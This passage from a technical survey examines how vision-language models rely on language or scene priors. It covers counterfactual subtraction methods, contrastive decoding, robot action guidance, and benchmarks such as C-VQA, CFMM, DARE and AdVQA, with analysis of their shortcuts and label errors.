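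The harmonic version has no such ceiling. It computes Z = σ(z_q) · σ(z_v) · σ(z_k) and uses log(Z/(1 + Z)) as the fused score. The factor σ(z_q) appears in both the full and the question-only score, so it nearly cancels in the subtraction. The question's remaining direct influence can shift an answer's score by at most log 2, or about 0.69, in either direction. This would explain why the harmonic version treats common and rare answers more evenly.

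Inversion doesn't fully explain SUM's results either. Inverted guessing scores about eight points lower than CF-VQA on the shifted yes/no questions and would get most of the held-out ones wrong, while CF-VQA gets two thirds of them right. Inverted guessing also does far better on number questions, where CF-VQA with UpDn stays at 13%.

The harmonic version is therefore the better evidence that subtraction can remove a prior without reversing it, although its overall gain on VQA-CP is smaller, at ten points instead of nearly fourteen.

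### Subtracting the image's effect as well

Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, point out that CF-VQA removes the direct effect of the question but leaves that of the image, so an object that dominates the picture can become the answer to almost anything. In their example, a picture of a woman and a cat is paired with the question "Is she eating?" The correct answer is "no", but CF-VQA answered "cat" with very high confidence. As in the "tennis" calculation above, this could happen because the question makes "cat" a very unlikely answer, so a moderate score from the other branches is enough to lift it to the top.

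Their method, Possible Worlds VQA, changes what the model subtracts. The counterfactual case now keeps both the question and the image and removes only the combined knowledge:

TIE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, z_v, c).

This removes both direct effects at once. They also use a more complicated fusion formula with a free parameter α, and report the best results at α = 1.5 among 11 values tried between 1 and 2.

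On VQA-CP, the method scored 59.06% with UpDn as the base model and 60.26% with S-MRL. Almost all of the improvement over CF-VQA came from number questions, where accuracy rose from 13.03% to 52.89% with UpDn and from 21.50% to 59.13% with S-MRL. Accuracy on "other" questions, which are hard to game, rose by less than half a point with either base model. With a third, SAN, the new fusion formula alone raised number accuracy from 12.4% to 37.6%, and the subtraction then raised it to 57.7%.

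It is hard to tell how much of this comes from better counting. Inverted guessing already gets close to the UpDn score on number questions. Vosoughi and colleagues report VQA v2 accuracy of 62.63% with UpDn, but their main comparison has no scores on held-out VQA-CP training questions, where an inversion would show up.

### The same subtraction in current models

Most current vision-language models generate an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list. Researchers have applied a similar subtraction to each token's score, a technique called contrastive decoding. It is mainly used to reduce object hallucination, in which a model mentions things that are not in the picture.

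Visual contrastive decoding, by Leng and colleagues, runs the same model twice, once with the real image v and once with a distorted image v′. In its basic form, the new score s′ of a token y is

s′(y) = s(y | v, q) + α [s(y | v, q) − s(y | v′, q)]

where α sets the strength. If the model is just as keen to write "yellow" when it can hardly see the banana, "yellow" gains nothing. A token whose score depends on the real picture gets a boost. Unlike CF-VQA, this needs no extra branches and no training, because the model's own guess from an unusable image stands in for the prior.

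Researchers have tried subtracting many other things. *Mask What Matters* (2026) describes instruction contrastive decoding, which leaves the picture unchanged and alters the instruction, for example by adding a role for the model to play. Another method, CODE, contrasts the model's own caption of the picture with an altered version of it. *Mask What Matters* also proposes a variant aligned with the objects in the picture.

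There is serious doubt about whether contrastive decoding reduces hallucination. Visual contrastive decoding showed large gains on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls those results "highly misleading" and concludes that contrastive decoding does not effectively address hallucination. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and attributes the gains on standard benchmarks to a change in decoding behaviour (how the model turns its scores into text).

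A change in decoding could raise a benchmark score in at least two ways without the model making better use of the picture. If a model says "yes" too often, pushing it towards "no" will improve its accuracy on a balanced set of questions. And if the ordinary model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, a method that picks the most likely token more often will avoid some unlucky picks. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, does the same without subtracting anything.

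*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* therefore asks researchers to compare such methods with greedy decoding and with "structureless controls", which presumably means subtracting something that carries no useful information. Teney and colleagues made much the same demand of VQA-CP methods in 2020, when they compared those methods with random guessing. The case against contrastive decoding is strongest for the yes/no benchmarks where the method seemed to do best, and it leaves open whether some form of subtraction could help elsewhere.

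### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from robotics. It studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Here the shortcut is the image. Robot training data often shows only a few tasks in each scene, so the scene alone is enough to predict what the robot should do.

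They demonstrated this by deleting the instruction. On a simulated benchmark called LIBERO, a model named OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of tasks with instructions and 69.1% without. In one part of the benchmark, where each scene has its own task, it scored 98.2% without instructions. In another part, where the scene is always the same and only the instruction identifies the task, it scored 10.0% without them.

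The LIBERO-CF benchmark keeps the familiar scenes but gives the robot a different task that is also possible there. Some of its 50 tasks use objects that were only background in training, and others use objects the model never saw in that training. The success rate measures how often the robot completes the task, and the grounding rate measures how often the gripper touches the object named in the instruction. The best of the three models in the main comparison, π0.5, succeeded at 13.2% of the new tasks and carried out the old training task instead in 60.9% of trials.

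The remedy, counterfactual action guidance, computes one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without).

With ω = 1 the robot behaves as usual. A higher value pushes it away from what the scene alone suggests, and ω − 1 has the same role as α in contrastive decoding. Fang and colleagues took the idea from classifier-free guidance, a similar technique in image generation. They also cite CF-VQA but list it as a training-time method, even though its subtraction happens when the model answers.

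They tested two ways to get the movement without an instruction. The "same model" version leaves the instruction out of the model's input, and the "separate model" version uses another model trained on images alone. All figures are percentages averaged over the four parts of LIBERO-CF.

| Model and method | Touches the named object | Completes the new task | Does the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
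| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0.5, same model | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5, separate model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, same model | 5.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, separate model | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |

The OpenVLA-OFT rows show the limits of subtraction. With a separate image-only model, the robot did the old task far less often but completed the new one in only 2.1% of trials. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill the model lacks. Stronger guidance doesn't solve this, since setting ω too high makes the movements less accurate.

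They also tried the separate-model version on a real robot arm, with ten trials per instruction. Task success rose by 17.2 percentage points on average, and they report that performance on the well-practised tasks held up. A method that merely reversed the robot's habits would have made it worse at those tasks. The SUM version of CF-VQA did badly on this kind of comparison. However, ten trials per instruction are too few to detect a small loss.

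Extra training demonstrations also helped. Fang and colleagues tested four of the new tasks with zero, one or two demonstrations of each. With none, guidance raised successes on one task from three in ten trials to eight, and the other three tasks stayed at zero. With two, guidance raised the total across all four tasks from 22 successes in 40 trials to 30.

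## C-VQA: questions that begin with "what if"

The C-VQA dataset by Zhang and colleagues contains thousands of questions like the one about the cats and the TV. To answer it, the model has to count the cats, notice that one is only on the screen, and work out that this cat would disappear if the screen went dark. CF-VQA, by contrast, uses ordinary questions.

Answering a hypothetical is a different skill from resisting a language prior. A model that always reports what is in the picture would get the green banana right but the cat question wrong, because the cat question is about something the picture doesn't show. So a C-VQA score, high or low, doesn't show whether a model can resist its language prior.

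Sampat had already proposed "what-if" questions about computer-generated scenes, in *Visual Question Answering (VQA) Models for Hypothetical Reasoning*, when Zhang and colleagues presented C-VQA as the first VQA dataset with hypotheticals in the question text. C-VQA added real photographs and tests of models built on large language models.

### Writing the questions with ChatGPT

The main part of the dataset has 3,144 questions about photographs from VQA v2, in three groups:

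| Group | Questions | Original question | What-if question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct numerical | 1,150 | "How many birds are there?" | "How many birds would there be if 3 birds came?" |
| Indirect numerical | 864 | "How many cats are in the image?" | "How many cats would there be if the TV was off?" |
| Yes/no (boolean) | 1,130 | "Is the ground wet?" | "Would the ground be wet if it was raining?" |

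Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 questions and answers by hand for each group and gave ChatGPT some of them as examples. ChatGPT then wrote most of the remaining direct and yes/no questions. For each one, it read the original question, chose a change, worked out the new answer, and then wrote the new question. It could not see the pictures, so it tended to remove all the objects instead of some of them. People therefore wrote all the indirect questions.

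The yes/no questions needed a different order of steps. When ChatGPT chose a change freely, the answer often stayed the same or became impossible to determine. The prompt therefore required ChatGPT to flip the answer first and then find a change that would make the new answer true. For example, if the question is "Is the ground wet?" and the ground is dry, the new answer has to be "yes", and the change could be that it rained.

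At least two people checked the item for each image. They removed questions that no longer depended on the picture or had no definite answer, and they corrected wrong answers. Some mistakes remained. One example in the published prompt starts with two zebras, then one leaves and two arrive. The working correctly gives 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, but the next line gives the new answer as 1. The dataset's Hugging Face page, titled *C VQA*, displays 100 of the direct questions. One of them asks how many white pillows there would be if two pillows were added, without giving the colour of the new ones. Another asks how many dogs would be black and how many would be brown, and the only accepted answer is "3".

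C-VQA also has 3,000 synthetic multiple-choice questions, 500 from each of six templates. Three templates are about flowers inside and outside coloured polygons, and the other three are about dots in circles. A program draws the pictures, so the right answers are known without anyone checking them by hand.

### Original and what-if accuracy

The table gives accuracy in percent, first on the original questions and then on the what-if versions. ViperGPT and VisProg write a short program that calls vision tools, and the program's output is the answer. The other models answer directly.

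| Model | Direct numerical | Indirect numerical | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 83.8 → 71.4 | 78.6 → 30.2 | 95.0 → 28.2 |
| VisProg | 40.3 → 39.9 | 38.4 → 16.8 | 75.4 → 29.5 |
| BLIP2 | 43.4 → 32.3 | 49.1 → 37.5 | 77.8 → 75.1 |
| InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 | 57.7 → 42.1 | 58.9 → 43.8 | 83.1 → 73.9 |
| InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B | 64.5 → 30.1 | 64.2 → 30.2 | 83.9 → 50.4 |
| LLaVA-13B | 31.2 → 31.2 | 38.3 → 31.4 | 67.3 → 64.3 |
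| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 62.0 → 41.0 | 66.4 → 41.2 | 88.0 → 60.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 65.1 → 30.7 | 69.2 → 29.4 | 88.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-4V (a tenth of the questions) | 50.4 → 14.6 | 56.8 → 40.7 | 65.9 → 48.0 |

No model got more than 44% of the indirect what-if questions right. Asking four of the models to "think step by step" left their scores about the same or lowered them.

Zhang and colleagues could test GPT-4V on only a random tenth of the questions, because access came late and had usage limits. Oddly, it did worst on the direct questions, which should be the easiest, since most need only one addition or subtraction. Reasoning alone was therefore probably not the problem. GPT-4V may, for example, have answered in a form that the scoring didn't accept, but Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this.

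Zhang and colleagues also report a gender bias. They used an earlier project's labels of apparent gender, which covered many of the photographs, to identify 510 images showing only men and 207 showing only women. For most of the models that answer directly, accuracy fell more between original and what-if questions when the picture showed women, but for the two program-writing models it fell more when the picture showed men. This is weak evidence of bias because the two sets of pictures come with different questions, and the same gap would appear if the pictures of women happened to have more of the harder what-if questions. Asking identical questions about matched pictures of men and women would be a better test.

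### Getting the answer without the picture

Because the yes/no answers were deliberately flipped using ChatGPT, a model could exploit the pattern by ignoring the "if" clause, answering the original question and then saying the opposite. If every answer flips, the model's what-if accuracy would equal its accuracy on the original questions. ViperGPT would then score 95.0% instead of 28.2%. Of the 14 models in Zhang and colleagues' full comparison, 11 would beat 75.1%, the best what-if score any of them actually got.

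The same calculation gives the score a model would get on the flipped questions by ignoring the "if" clause. VisProg answered 75.4% of the original questions correctly, so it would get 24.6% of the flipped ones right this way. Its actual score was only slightly higher, at 29.5%. ViperGPT would have scored 5% but got 28.2%, so it must have taken the hypothetical into account at least some of the time.

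A model can answer many of these questions without the picture. The prompt's eight yes/no examples include "Would these vegetables be cooked if they were raw?" and "Would the sky be clear if it was cloudy?", and a reader can answer all eight from the text alone. Such items test whether the model reads the question properly, not whether it uses the image. Even so, six of the 14 models scored below the roughly 55% they would have got by always giving the more common answer.

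The direct numerical questions have a similar weakness. Of the 100 on the Hugging Face page, 11 give the answer away, such as the one that asks how many bags there would be if there were no bags to see. Many of the others are easy to guess because photographs often show just one of something. Consider a rule that never uses the picture:

- If the question adds or multiplies objects, assume there was one to begin with.
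- If it removes some of them, answer "1".
- If the question gives the answer away, use that answer.

This rule gets 61 of the 100 right. No model that answers directly scored above 42.1% on the whole group. The rule was written with knowledge of those 100 answers, so it would probably do somewhat worse on the other 1,050 questions. But it shows that a model could score well here without counting anything.

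Guessing of this kind may also explain why LLaVA-13B's accuracy did not drop at all on direct questions. Zhang and colleagues found that it often got the what-if question right and the original question wrong. A model that can't count the plates in a picture shouldn't be able to calculate how many there would be with two more. Pair accuracy would have revealed this pattern, but the paper reports only separate accuracies for the original and what-if questions.

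Researchers had found a related shortcut in CLEVRER, a dataset of videos in which simple objects collide. Some of its questions are about what would happen if one object were removed. If that object never hits anything, removing it changes nothing, and a model can answer by describing the video as it is. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) reports that a model called Aloe had 75% accuracy on the what-if questions, but 59.8% on the harder ones, where the removed object does hit others and this shortcut would fail. C-VQA's yes/no questions have the opposite problem, because the hypothetical almost always changes the answer. Adding hypotheticals that make no difference, such as "Would the cat be asleep if the wall was blue?", would stop a model from scoring well by always reversing its original answer.

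### Where the errors come from

A wrong answer to a what-if question could come from misreading the picture, getting the arithmetic wrong or mishandling the hypothetical. C-VQA's scores alone don't distinguish between these causes, but some of the comparisons help to.

Misreading the picture can't explain the whole drop on direct questions, because the original and what-if versions ask about the same objects in the same photograph. InstructBLIP with the Vicuna-7B language model counted better than InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 on the original direct questions (64.5% to 57.7%), but much worse on the what-if versions (30.1% to 42.1%). The two versions differ in their language model, so the extra errors probably come from how that model handles the question.

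Arithmetic doesn't explain ViperGPT's errors either, since a program can add and subtract perfectly. Zhang and colleagues read some of its programs and found that the code sometimes represented the hypothetical incorrectly or left it out. They also tried six other language models for writing the code, and none got more than 26.2% of the indirect questions right.

Perception could still matter for the indirect questions. The original question asks only for the number of cats, so a model can get it right without noticing that one is on a screen. Zhang and colleagues argue that models do worse when a question needs more reasoning steps. ViperGPT's scores fit this, as they dropped 12.4 points on direct questions and 48.4 on indirect ones. Models that answer directly fit it less well. LLaVA-1.5-13B dropped 21.0 points on direct questions and 25.2 on indirect ones, and InstructBLIP with Flan-T5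 dropped about 15 on both. The indirect group also has more answers of 0, 1 and 2, which may make guessing easier.

On the synthetic pictures, perception was clearly the problem. The three models with reported results scored between 16.7% and 26.9% on the original questions, where random guessing gives 25%. One of them, InstructBLIP with Vicuna, gave random answers even when it only had to count the flowers. ViperGPT had no tool to check whether a flower was inside a polygon, but it often wrote correct code for the hypothetical. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these questions about hypothetical reasoning in the models tested.

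A more direct test would put the relevant facts in the text, for example "There are three cats, and one is on the TV screen." If the model then answers correctly, its problem was reading the picture, and if it still fails, it has trouble with the hypothetical or the arithmetic.

### CFMM, a broader test with fewer giveaways

In *Eyes Can Deceive*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) criticise C-VQA for its narrow range of questions and for accepting only numbers and yes/no answers. Their own benchmark, CFMM, has 1,200 photographs with five questions each. For each photograph, people wrote one ordinary question and one what-if version of it. GPT-4V, given the picture, then wrote three more what-if versions, which people checked. The questions cover counting, colour, shape, size, direction and common sense. Each has two answer options, and the one to which the model assigns the higher probability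 is taken as its answer.

CFMM forbids "information leakage", meaning the answer may not appear in the "if" clause. "If I painted this bus blue, what color would it be?" breaks this rule, and so does the question about painting the banana blue. Some of CFMM's hypotheticals leave the answer unchanged, so a model can't succeed by always reversing the original answer.

Li and colleagues tested seven open models. Averaged over the six topics, the models got 71–83% of the ordinary questions right and 57–64% of the what-if questions, where chance is 50%. Pair accuracy was 40–50%, against 25% by chance. On counting, Qwen-VL fell from 86.78% to 50.65%, which is about chance. The models did best on colour, getting about 70–77% of the what-if questions right, while most scored only a little above chance on direction.

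Li and colleagues conclude that models answer from the image and ignore the hypothetical. Their evidence is that a model that answers the ordinary question correctly is slightly more likely to get the what-if version wrong. This would happen if the model gave the same answer to both, but the effect is small. Qwen-VL answered both versions of a counting question correctly 42% of the time, compared with the roughly 44% expected if its successes on the two versions were unrelated. The main results combine hypotheticals that change the answer with hypotheticals that don't. Separate scores would show whether models ignore the "if" clause, since a model that did would do badly on the first kind and well on the second.

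Giving the models one solved example had uneven effects. Qwen-VL's accuracy on what-if counting questions rose from 50.65% to 64.44%, so part of its difficulty may have been interpreting the questions. But InstructBLIP's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 61.52% to 38.94%, well below chance. An example that included step-by-step reasoning didn't help consistently either. Li and colleagues suggest that the models, with about seven billion parameters, were too small to benefit.

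### What is known about newer models

The newest models with published accuracies on the original C-VQA appear to be those of late 2023, including GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5, CogVLM and Qwen-VL, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, ran newer models on C-VQA's questions but changed the task. They split each question into four stages: identifying the relevant variables, drawing a causal graph, finding what the hypothetical changes, and working out the result. At each stage, they gave the model the correct answers to the earlier stages. They scored the third stage by accuracy and the others by F1, which penalises both missing and extra items.

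In the last stage, which tests the final outcome, GPT-5 scored 72.0 on the counting questions and 74.5 on the yes/no questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8 and 56.8. On CRASS, a text-only set of what-if questions, the two models scored 88.0 and 75.2. When Yang and colleagues added an object detector, the four models tested scored about 16 to 32 points higher on identifying the variables in the counting questions. This suggests that a large part of the difficulty is still finding the relevant things in the picture.

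These figures need caution because the labels include descriptions of reasoning steps. For a picture with one plate and a question that adds two more, the reference answers list "visual plate detection mechanism" and "numerical addition operation" as variables. A model could count the plates correctly, answer "3" and still lose points for describing the steps differently. GPT-5 also scored surprisingly low on outcomes, given that it already had the original count and the change. Noisy labels or strict matching seem at least as likely to explain this as poor arithmetic.

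Other benchmarks from 2025 use the word "counterfactual" for somewhat different tasks. *MME-CC* (2025), by ByteDance and Nanjing University, has 60 items that instruct the model to give the reverse of the answer that the picture supports. Reversing the answer would be a shortcut in C-VQA, but here it is the task, so the model doesn't have to imagine a changed scene. The main results combine these items with two other tasks, and in that combined category Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.63%, GPT-5 scored 66.47% and people scored 95.92%. Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision, a ByteDance model, scored 66.70% when it reasoned before answering and 30.43% when it didn't. Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to help newer models with instructions of this kind, although the combined scores don't show how much of the gain comes from the reversed-answer items. The researchers also used leading models to filter out easy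 items, which lowers all the models' scores.

*VMDT* (2025), a set of tests for video models, puts a hypothetical before a question about a video. For questions about objects, the hypothetical names at least two objects, and the new answer is always one of them. Naming only one would make the question too easy. A model could still narrow down the answer from the text, which CFMM's rule against leakage is meant to prevent. The best model, InternVL2.5-78B, averaged 66.7%.

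The results in *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025) are harder to interpret. On its video benchmark, CounterVQA, the small open model Qwen3-VL 8B scored 60.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.5% and GPT-4o only 6.2%. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o is ten times worse at hypotheticals than Qwen3-VL 8B, so the answer format may have affected the scores. Further training on the task raised Qwen3-VL 8B's score to 72.6%, but raised the older Qwen2.5-VL 7B's only from 8.3% to 9.3%.

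## Reworded questions, and questions people wrote to fool a model

Testers can also change a question without adding a hypothetical, either by rewording it or by having people write new questions about the same image until a model gets one wrong. Rewording shows whether an answer depends on the question's meaning or its exact wording. Collecting the questions a model gets wrong produces a harder test, but the scores are easy to misread.

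### Two ways to fail a reworded question

Suppose a model correctly answers "green" to "What colour is the banana?" If a tester rewords this as "The banana is what colour?", the answer should stay the same. If the tester changes one word to get "What colour is the bowl?", the answer should change, unless the bowl is green too.

A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer when a question is reworded but means the same thing, probably because it has tied its answer to particular words. It is insensitive if it keeps its answer when the meaning changes, perhaps because it relied on whatever stands out in the picture and skipped part of the question. A test needs both kinds of rewording, because a model that says "yes" to everything would look consistent on a test in which the meaning never changed.

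VQA-Rephrasings, a dataset with three alternative phrasings of each question, tests only for oversensitivity. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) trained PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from Google, on VQA v2. The model then scored 86.29% on VQA v2's validation questions and 78.90% on the rephrased ones.

### Replacing words automatically

Stoikou, Lymperaiou and Stamou (2023), in *Knowledge-Based Counterfactual Queries for Visual Question Answering*, used a program to make both kinds of change. It chose replacements for most words using WordNet, a database that links words to their synonyms and to broader and narrower terms. For colours, it used the distance between their red, green and blue values. The table shows how often a model called ViLT gave the original correct answer on VQA v2 before and after each replacement.

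| Replacement | Example | Should the answer change? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym (adjective) | small → tiny | No | 75.1 → 56.9 |
| Synonym (verb) | see → watch | No | 76.8 → 64.1 |
| Broader noun | dog → canine | No | 75.2 → 60.8 |
| Narrower noun | dog → labrador | Sometimes | 75.1 → 56.3 |
| Related noun | dog → wolf | Often | 76.9 → 54.0 |
| Similar colour | white → beige | Rarely | 70.0 → 48.3 |
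| Distant colour | white → black | Usually | 69.6 → 45.8 |
| Noun deleted | "the white small _" | Sometimes | 76.9 → 59.1 |

Stoikou and colleagues did not write new correct answers for the altered questions, so a drop in accuracy does not always mean the model made mistakes. If the picture shows a dog and the question now asks about a wolf, a perfect model would change its answer and be marked wrong. Only the first three rows measure oversensitivity directly, and accuracy in those rows fell by 13 to 18 points.

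Even those drops are hard to interpret, because the WordNet substitutions ignored context. They turned "Is this a hot dog?" into "Is this a raging dog?" and "Do you see any motorcycle helmets?" into "Do you understand any motorcycle helmets?" Replacing an adjective with a supposed synonym lowered ViLT's accuracy about as much as deleting a noun. This could mean that the model is brittle or that many of the synonyms were bad. PaliGemma lost about seven points when the whole question was rephrased, which suggests that bad synonyms are part of the explanation, although PaliGemma is a newer model.

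Some individual answers are more informative. When asked how many glasses had red wine, ViLT answered "6", and when "red" was changed to "gold", it gave the sensible answer "0". But when "What bird is on the man's bike?" became "What bird is on the man's truck?", it still answered "parrot", though there was no truck. When "What color is the horse?" became "What color is the zebra?", its answer changed from "brown" to "black and white". The animal in the picture was still a brown horse, so the new answer came from a language prior.

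Stoikou and colleagues also derive general rules from such cases, for example that ViLT handles broader terms well for animals but badly for clothing. They illustrate each rule with an example or two and don't report how often it holds, so the rules are better treated as hypotheses about one model.

### DARE: the same question with different options

In a multiple-choice test, the options can be reworded as well. Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić (2025), in *DARE*, wrote about 1,200 test questions in five categories:

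- **Conditional counting**, such as how many of the people are sitting.
- **Ordering**, which is about where objects are relative to each other.
- **Visual commonsense**, such as what a person in the picture will probably do next.
- **Culture**, which covers things like holidays, dishes and customs.
- **Trick**, which targets mistakes that GPT-4 or Gemini made when describing the picture.

They then varied the test by giving the same question with three different sets of options, allowing anywhere from none to all four options to be correct, rewriting the instructions, and asking for the answer in different formats, such as a single letter or JSON (a structured format that software can read).

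Changing the options had a large effect. In the table, the first figure is the accuracy with one set of options, and the second is the worst-case accuracy, the share of questions the model got right with all three sets. The models answered in ordinary text. Visual commonsense is not in the table because its questions have only one set of options.

| | Counting | Ordering | Culture | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
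| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.2 → 36.4 | 78.1 → 53.2 | 75.3 → 41.1 | 69.9 → 38.8 |
| GPT-4 | 48.4 → 46.9 | 48.4 → 26.0 | 83.0 → 67.3 | 55.0 → 34.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 49.2 → 16.8 | 54.0 → 23.6 | 71.3 → 63.5 | 53.7 → 23.6 |
| Idefics2 | 44.8 → 18.8 | 59.5 → 31.0 | 84.4 → 51.7 | 59.8 → 37.5 |
| People (one set) | 92 | 96 | 82 | 92 |

Counting gives the cleanest comparison, because the correct number stays the same and only its wording changes, from "3" to "there are 3", for example. In the other categories, the three sets can have different correct answers, such as a position relative to a different object. (GPT-4's tiny drop on counting may be a misprint. In the other two output formats it lost 22.4 and 29.2 points.)

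Part of each drop comes from lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to 43% of the counting questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. It would get about 57% right on one set but only about 44% right on all three, because it would rarely guess right all three times. Gemini's scores were 57.2% and 36.4%, so guessing could explain about two thirds of its drop. By the same calculation, guessing could explain about half of LLaVA's. The rest of each drop is real inconsistency. Worst-case accuracy is useful because it removes most of the credit for lucky guesses.

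The results for output format are weak evidence about vision. Idefics2 scored 0% in every category when it had to answer in JSON, because it couldn't produce the format. But when the number of correct options could vary, it scored 100% in JSON on questions where none of the options was correct, and 0% on all the others. The scoring presumably treated its unreadable output as a choice of "none". A score on questions with no correct option is therefore hard to interpret without the score on questions that have one.

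The wording of the instructions also affected accuracy. When LLaVA 1.6 had to give counts in JSON, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 20 points across three versions of the instructions that contained the same information.

These models belong to the GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 generation, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. Sterz and colleagues found that newer versions of each model usually did better, and that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash clearly improved on counting and ordering.

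### Asking questions until the model fails

The "trick" questions come from mistakes that models made in their descriptions. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, had people look for mistakes in a live conversation with a model. The resulting dataset, AdVQA, is a large collection of adversarial items, built in three stages:

1. A paid online worker saw a photograph and typed a question, and the model answered at once. The worker continued until the model got one wrong or until ten questions had failed to fool it. A magnifier let workers inspect small details.
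2. Two other workers judged whether the model's answer was really wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the picture was both needed and sufficient to answer it. A third worker settled disagreements.
3. Ten more people answered each surviving question, with "unanswerable" as an option.

The model in the loop was MoViE+MCAN, which had won the 2020 VQA competition. Workers asked it 208,932 questions and claimed 85,537 failures, of which the checkers upheld 75,571. It took about five attempts and three and a half minutes to find a failure. Sheng and colleagues then sampled one or two questions per photograph, which left 46,807. (The preprint, in which Sheng and colleagues describe a smaller collection of 28,522 questions, has somewhat different scores.)

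| | VQA v2 (%) | AdVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 89.01 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy in the loop | 73.58 | 13.89 |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again | 69.81 | 30.02 |
| VisualBERT | 70.40 | 31.96 |
| M4C, which can read text in pictures | 67.66 | 36.57 |
| BERT, question only | 43.59 | 30.24 |
| Most common answer for each question type | not reported | 31.86 |

Models that scored within about ten points of people on VQA v2 scored more than 50 points below them on AdVQA. Most did no better than BERT, a language model that was not given the picture.

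Language priors explain only some of this. Workers had found that the model was bad at counting and reading, so they often asked about both. Questions with a number as the answer made up 36% of AdVQA's test set, compared with 12% of VQA v2's. In one example, a worker asked how many cartoon drawings were on a cat's tie. The answer was four, but three models answered one, one and two. A model can get such a question wrong because it can't make out the tie, even if no language prior affects its answer.

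The yes/no questions also had a new skew toward "no". Always answering "no" scored about 66%, while the retrained MoViE+MCAN scored about 50%. The original model probably answered "yes" too often, so the questions it got wrong were mostly ones where "no" was correct. Collecting a model's failures can therefore create a shortcut much like the one in VQA-CP, where choosing answers the model doesn't usually give raises the score. When Sheng and colleagues trained VisualBERT further on AdVQA's validation questions, its test score rose from 31.96% to 39.49%, and some of that gain may come from learning the new answer frequencies.

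### Newer models on AdVQA

Huang and colleagues appear to report the most recent scores on AdVQA, using its 10,000 validation questions. PaliGemma-3B scored 30.46% before training on VQA v2 and 49.82% afterwards, and the best of several training methods reached 50.99%. On the same questions, M4C had scored 36.93% in 2021 and people had scored 88.46%.

A small model from 2024 closed about a quarter of the gap between M4C and people. It might have done better with higher-resolution images, because Huang and colleagues reduced each image to 224 by 224 pixels, while the people who wrote the questions had a magnifier. There seems to be no published AdVQA score for a leading model from 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known how hard the questions would be for those models.

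### What happens when failures become the test

A dataset of failures exaggerates the weakness of the model that produced them. Suppose a model gets a borderline question right in half of its training runs, depending on the random starting values. If the copy in the loop gets it wrong, the question enters the dataset and counts as a certain failure for that copy, but a retrained copy would still have an even chance of getting it right. This probably explains most of the 16-point gap between the two copies of MoViE+MCAN. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the workers partly "overfit to the model instance", learning the quirks of one copy. They also note that they used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best version of every other model, which they couldn't do for the one in the loop.

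The retrained copy still got about 70% of the questions wrong, and so did models with different designs. So most of the failures came from weaknesses that models in 2021 shared.

Selecting the questions a model fails also concentrates errors in the answer key. Suppose testers have 1,000 candidate questions, and the key is wrong for 50 of them. The model fails 10% of the other 950, which gives 95 real failures. Assume it answers all 50 mislabelled questions correctly and is marked wrong each time. The testers then see 145 failures, about a third of which are errors in the key.

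In general, if the key is wrong for a share *e* of the candidates and the model fails a share *f* of the rest, the share of apparent failures that are really errors in the key is

e / (e + (1 − e) · f).

Bad labels make up a larger share of a model's apparent failures as the model improves. With the same 5% of bad labels, they make up 15% of the apparent failures of a model that fails 30% of the correctly labeled questions, 34% if it fails 10%, and 72% if it fails 2%. A test built from the questions a very good model appears to fail could therefore consist mostly of mislabeled questions.

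A label error rate of 5% is realistic. In *MVI-Bench* (2025), which tests models with misleading pictures, reviewers disagreed about roughly 5% of the items that trained annotators wrote, although a disagreement doesn't always mean the label is wrong.

Ambiguous questions cause the same trouble, and AdVQA has some even after checking. The model in the loop would have scored zero if every failure were clear-cut, but it scored 13.89% because an answer earns credit when any of the ten people also gave it. So for at least that share of the questions, one or more people agreed with an answer that the checkers had judged wrong. On questions where all ten people gave the same answer, the model scored 0.18%.

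Adversarial questions also become outdated. A question that was hard because models couldn't read signs becomes easy once they can, so a later model may score well without being any better at resisting misleading input. And when a new model does badly, the way the questions were originally selected no longer explains why. Sterz and colleagues advise using their "trick" questions only for models that did not supply the flawed descriptions, but their tables include GPT-4 and Gemini, and Gemini got the highest score on those questions.

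### Several models and independent checks

One remedy is to try the questions on several models while writing them, so that they don't depend on the quirks of one. In *WorldBench* (2026), annotators try each question on four leading models, and at least one model has to get it wrong. Annotators also explain the correct answer when a question might confuse others.

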